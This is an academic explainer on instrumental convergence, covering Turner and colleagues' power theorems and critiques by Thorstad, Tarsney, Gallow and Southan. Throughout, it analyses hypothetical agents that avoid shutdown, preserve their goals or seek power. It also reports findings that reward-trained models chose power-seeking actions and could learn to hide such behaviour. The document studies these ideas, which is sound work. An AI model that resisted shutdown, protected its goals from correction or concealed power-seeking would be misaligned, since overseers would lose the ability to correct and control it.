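Suppose rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. In a shutdown state that the agent can never leave, its power is 1/2, because it will collect that one state's reward forever. If it can instead choose between two states and stay in either, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Turner and colleagues also consider a room with two states where the agent can stay in only one and must leave the other after each step there. Starting from the state where it can stay, its power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is 0.61 when γ is 0.5. In the example with nine destinations, an agent that keeps running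 has a power of 0.9, the average of the highest of nine draws.

These values depend on the distribution of rewards. If the only reward is for being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power of all. Turner and colleagues therefore prove results about most ways of rearranging a set of rewards among the states. Applied to the off switch, their symmetry argument has four steps:

1. Take any reward function that makes shutdown strictly the best outcome.
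2. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the destinations.
3. Under the new reward function, running is best. Repeating the swap recovers the original function, so two different functions never lead to the same result.
4. Running is therefore best under at least as many rearrangements as shutdown is.

In this example, nine different swaps are possible, one for each destination, and their results do not overlap, so running is favoured nine times as often. The general theorems guarantee only "at least as many", and Turner and colleagues leave open whether more symmetries always produce a stronger tendency.

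The same argument applies whenever the futures that one action leaves open include a copy of the futures that another leaves open, and the agent cannot reach either set in any other way. One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man, in which the player dies if a ghost catches him. Death leads to a fixed "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of different final states. If the agent maximizes its average reward in the long run, avoiding immediate death is optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

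*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) credits Turner and colleagues with a formal statement of the instrumental convergence thesis, and notes that later work extended the results to some suboptimal policies and to agents that learn their own goals. In that statement, the option with more power is not always the one most agents would choose, because power is an average and a few reward functions with a lot at stake can outweigh the rest. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors and has one of three equally likely reward functions. Two of them assign 0.5 to the first door and 0.4 to the second, while the third assigns 0 to the first and 1 to the second. The second door offers more power, 0.6 against 0.33, but the first is better under two of the three reward functions. Turner and colleagues describe an environment of their own where seeking power is a detour for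 most reward functions.

### Power and value of control

Power is closely related to value of control, because both depend on the best utility that the agent can attain. Value of control compares two situations under one utility function. Averaged over a family of utility functions u, it is a difference between two average attainable values:

E_u[value of control] = E_u[best utility with control] − E_u[best utility without it].

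Suppose a human operator tosses a fair coin to decide whether to switch the agent off. Without control of the switch, the agent can expect 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7, averaged over uniform utilities. With control, it can choose the best of all ten outcomes, worth 10/11 ≈ 0.91 on average. Control of the switch therefore raises its average attainable value by about 0.21.

This average also doesn't show whether agents tend to prefer the switch on or off, because for a tenth of the sampled utility functions the agent would use its new control to switch itself off. The preference becomes visible when the switch is fixed at the same setting for every utility function. Fixing it at "on" raises the average utility from 0.7 to 0.9, and fixing it at "off" lowers it to 0.5.

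Like value of control, power measures what would be useful to an agent, whether or not the agent can get it. The agent's decision does not affect the operator's coin, so the agent has no control incentive on this switch, however much power the switch would give it. Turner and colleagues account for ability by comparing actions that the agent can take. Their theorems rank these actions, and control incentives add to this by identifying the variables through which an action is useful.

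### Useful, pursued and pursued at any cost

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's statement of the thesis contains two claims. The first is that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue those things. Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

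This distinction applies to control incentives too. Suppose the money from robbing a bank is worth 10 to a man and the harm done is worth −100. His best decision is not to rob the bank. If he had the same money without robbing the bank, his utility would be 10 higher, so he has a control incentive on his bank balance even though he will not commit the robbery.

According to Thorstad, arguments for catastrophic risk from AI need an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that Turner and colleagues do not establish this. Their theorems concern keeping options open, and resistance to shutdown mainly helps explain why people could not stop an agent already trying to take over. An agent may also want power, in their sense, to help people or save the whales.

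Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and they say that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power disempowers others. The causal theory doesn't explain this either. A control incentive has no single size, so its presence doesn't indicate how far an agent would go to control a variable.

Another objection is that the thesis does not explain what it means to promote a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs such an account, and that two kinds from the philosophical literature do not support the argument's dangerous versions. For a given model, the comparison of expected utilities in a control incentive determines what counts as promoting a goal, but it gives no reason to expect the dangerous cases to be common.

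The comparison also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, but Thorstad notes that artificial agents may not. This affects the causal account as much as it affects Turner and colleagues' theorems, except where the directed-path test rules out an incentive.

### What rearranged utilities reveal about a real agent

Thorstad's most general objection is that an agent acts on its own utilities, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose Thorstad can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a utility function that favours robbery, but this does not mean he could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but would hardly make him more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, most rearrangements of a shutdown-seeking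 agent's utilities would make it avoid shutdown, but its training may have made those rearrangements very unlikely.

The strength of this argument depends on how training changes the distribution of utilities. In the example with nine destinations, if training adds 0.5 to the utility of shutdown and the utilities are otherwise still drawn at random, the probability that running is best falls from 0.9 to 0.4. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking.

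Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses random utilities only to represent what someone should expect if they know nothing about an agent's final goals. In reply to Thorstad, he separates the claim that agents tend to pursue power by default from two further premises. One is that designers could not be confident of having removed this tendency before deployment, and the other is that a superhuman agent that wanted power would be catastrophically dangerous. Tarsney defends only the claim about the default, and is unsure how hard it will be to train the tendency away.

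Evidence about how training affects power-seeking is mixed. Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused on moral grounds. But an answer in conversation is weak evidence of what an agent would do under pressure to succeed. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites a 2023 finding that language models trained to maximise their reward in a game took the most power-seeking actions. It also warns that penalising visible power-seeking could teach a system to seek power more discreetly.

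None of this affects the control incentive, which an analyst calculates from the agent's actual utility function. In the example, almost every draw still has a control incentive on R after training has made shutdown more attractive. The dispute is about how many agents would want R to be "on".

### Counting outcomes

Any claim about most goals depends on how finely the modeller divides the outcomes. Thorstad shows this by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of states that an agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep.

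Suppose Dreamland offers 90 dreams and the world still offers nine destinations. If all 99 utilities are independent draws, a dream is best with probability 90/99, or about 0.91. Most agents would now enter Dreamland and stay there, for the same reason that most agents avoided shutdown.

Thorstad argues that either response is a problem for the original argument. If most agents would enter Dreamland, designers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the dreams are much the same and value them alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want, and there is no reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown just because it is a single state.

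A defender can answer that designers train agents to bring about particular results in the world, so these agents will distinguish between the nine destinations more than between dreams. If the agent values all dreams equally, they count as one outcome and running is again best with probability 0.9. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about what agents care about. If the agent also valued all nine destinations equally, the probability would be only 0.5. The defender therefore concedes Thorstad's wider point that an argument for convergence cannot start from complete ignorance of the agent's goals.

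The causal account does not involve counting outcomes, but it has a related weakness, because merging or splitting variables can change which of them pass the directed-path test.

### Options without a ranking

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even when an agent's desires are random, instrumental rationality favours choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve the agent's desires. Suppose an agent can have outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D, and each outcome's utility is drawn independently from the same uniform distribution. The coin toss is best in 7/24 of cases, about 29 per cent, which is less than the one third expected if no kind of option had an advantage. This is because the average of two draws is less likely to be very high than a single draw.

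Gallow nevertheless doubts that agents would seek power in a dangerous sense. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that agents tend to keep their options open, but disempowering people could close options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. An agent can also tend to preserve its options without tending to make them as secure as possible. Whether taking power from people would open or close options depends on the environment, and a causal graph alone is not enough to determine it.

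Tarsney replies that Gallow and Thorstad mainly show that the claim that agents seek power by default lacks support, and he tries to provide that support. He considers the existing theorems too narrow because they assume rewards that add up over time and particular kinds of environment. His own framework has an agent that maximises expected utility in a decision tree with a finite number of outcomes. He draws the agent's utility function at random from a distribution that treats all rearrangements of the same utilities across outcomes as equally likely and rules out no utility function in advance.

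Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal to some extent, but that no notion of power with this property can rank all of an agent's options. The off switch shows how rankings can fail. Suppose a running agent may have to accept a random destination instead of choosing its own. The table gives the probability that running is strictly better than shutting down, and the probability of the reverse, for three families of utility functions that treat all ten outcomes alike.

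| Utilities of the ten outcomes | Agent chooses the destination | Chance chooses the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and uniform | running 0.9, shutdown 0.1 | running 0.5, shutdown 0.5 |
| One is worth 1, the rest 0 | running 0.9, shutdown 0.1 | running 0.9, shutdown 0.1 |
| One is worth 0, the rest 1 | running 0.1, shutdown 0, otherwise tied | running 0.1, shutdown 0.9 |

When the agent can choose, running beats shutdown more often than it loses in every row. When chance chooses, the order depends on the family. If only one outcome is good, a random destination at least offers some hope of it, but if only one is bad, shutdown is usually safe and a random destination is a risk. Knowing that the agent could end up in nine places by running is therefore not enough to predict whether it will want to run. (The last two families rule out most utility functions, which Tarsney does not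 allow, but the pattern would survive if a little random noise were added to every utility.)

Instrumental convergence is more predictive the closer an agent is to absolute power. A free choice among all ten outcomes is at least as good as any other option under every utility function. If an attempt to get this choice succeeds with probability 0.99, its expected utility is at most 0.01 below the best possible on a scale from 0 to 1. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Value of control is also never negative, whatever the agent wants.

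### Keeping the same goal

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, object to one claim of instrumental convergence, that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. If an agent abandons the goal of making paperclips and then makes none, it has not failed to take the means to any goal it still has. They conclude that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

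In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one reader replied that designers will probably build systems that judge the future by their present values, since humans roughly do this and current AI systems seem to as well. Another possible reply is that an agent might refuse a new goal because it believes pursuing it would be wrong. Southan accepts that this could be a reason to refuse, but points out that the convergence thesis does not assume moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, so its defenders cannot rely on moral facts here.

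A causal graph helps locate the disagreement. Let the decision be whether to accept a new goal, and let G be the goal the agent has tomorrow, which determines what it then does. Suppose the agent will make 60 paperclips if it keeps its current goal. If it accepts the new one, it will make none but will achieve the new goal completely, for a score of 100. What the utility node represents determines whether there is a control incentive on G and which goal the agent prefers.

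| What today's decision maximises | Keep the goal | Change it | Control incentive on G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 60 | 0 | present |
| Success at whatever goal it has tomorrow | 60 | 100 | present |
| Today's reward only | no difference | no difference | absent |

The reader's reply describes the first row, where the agent protects its goal. In the second row, the agent has a control incentive on the same variable but wants its goal to change. Southan and colleagues dispute whether rationality by itself puts an agent in the first row. Their objection does not affect the control incentive, because the modeller decides what the agent maximises before drawing the graph. But it does mean that an analyst who draws a utility node for today's goal has assumed the concern for the future that goal preservation requires, rather than deriving it from rationality.

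Even an agent in the first row may sometimes prefer a new goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* mentions agents that would benefit from changing their goals so that they always honour contracts. If a supplier would deal only with an agent that had made this change, and the supplier's wire raised production from 60 paperclips to 80, the agent would make more paperclips by changing its goal to include honouring contracts. It would still have a control incentive on G, but to change the goal rather than preserve it.
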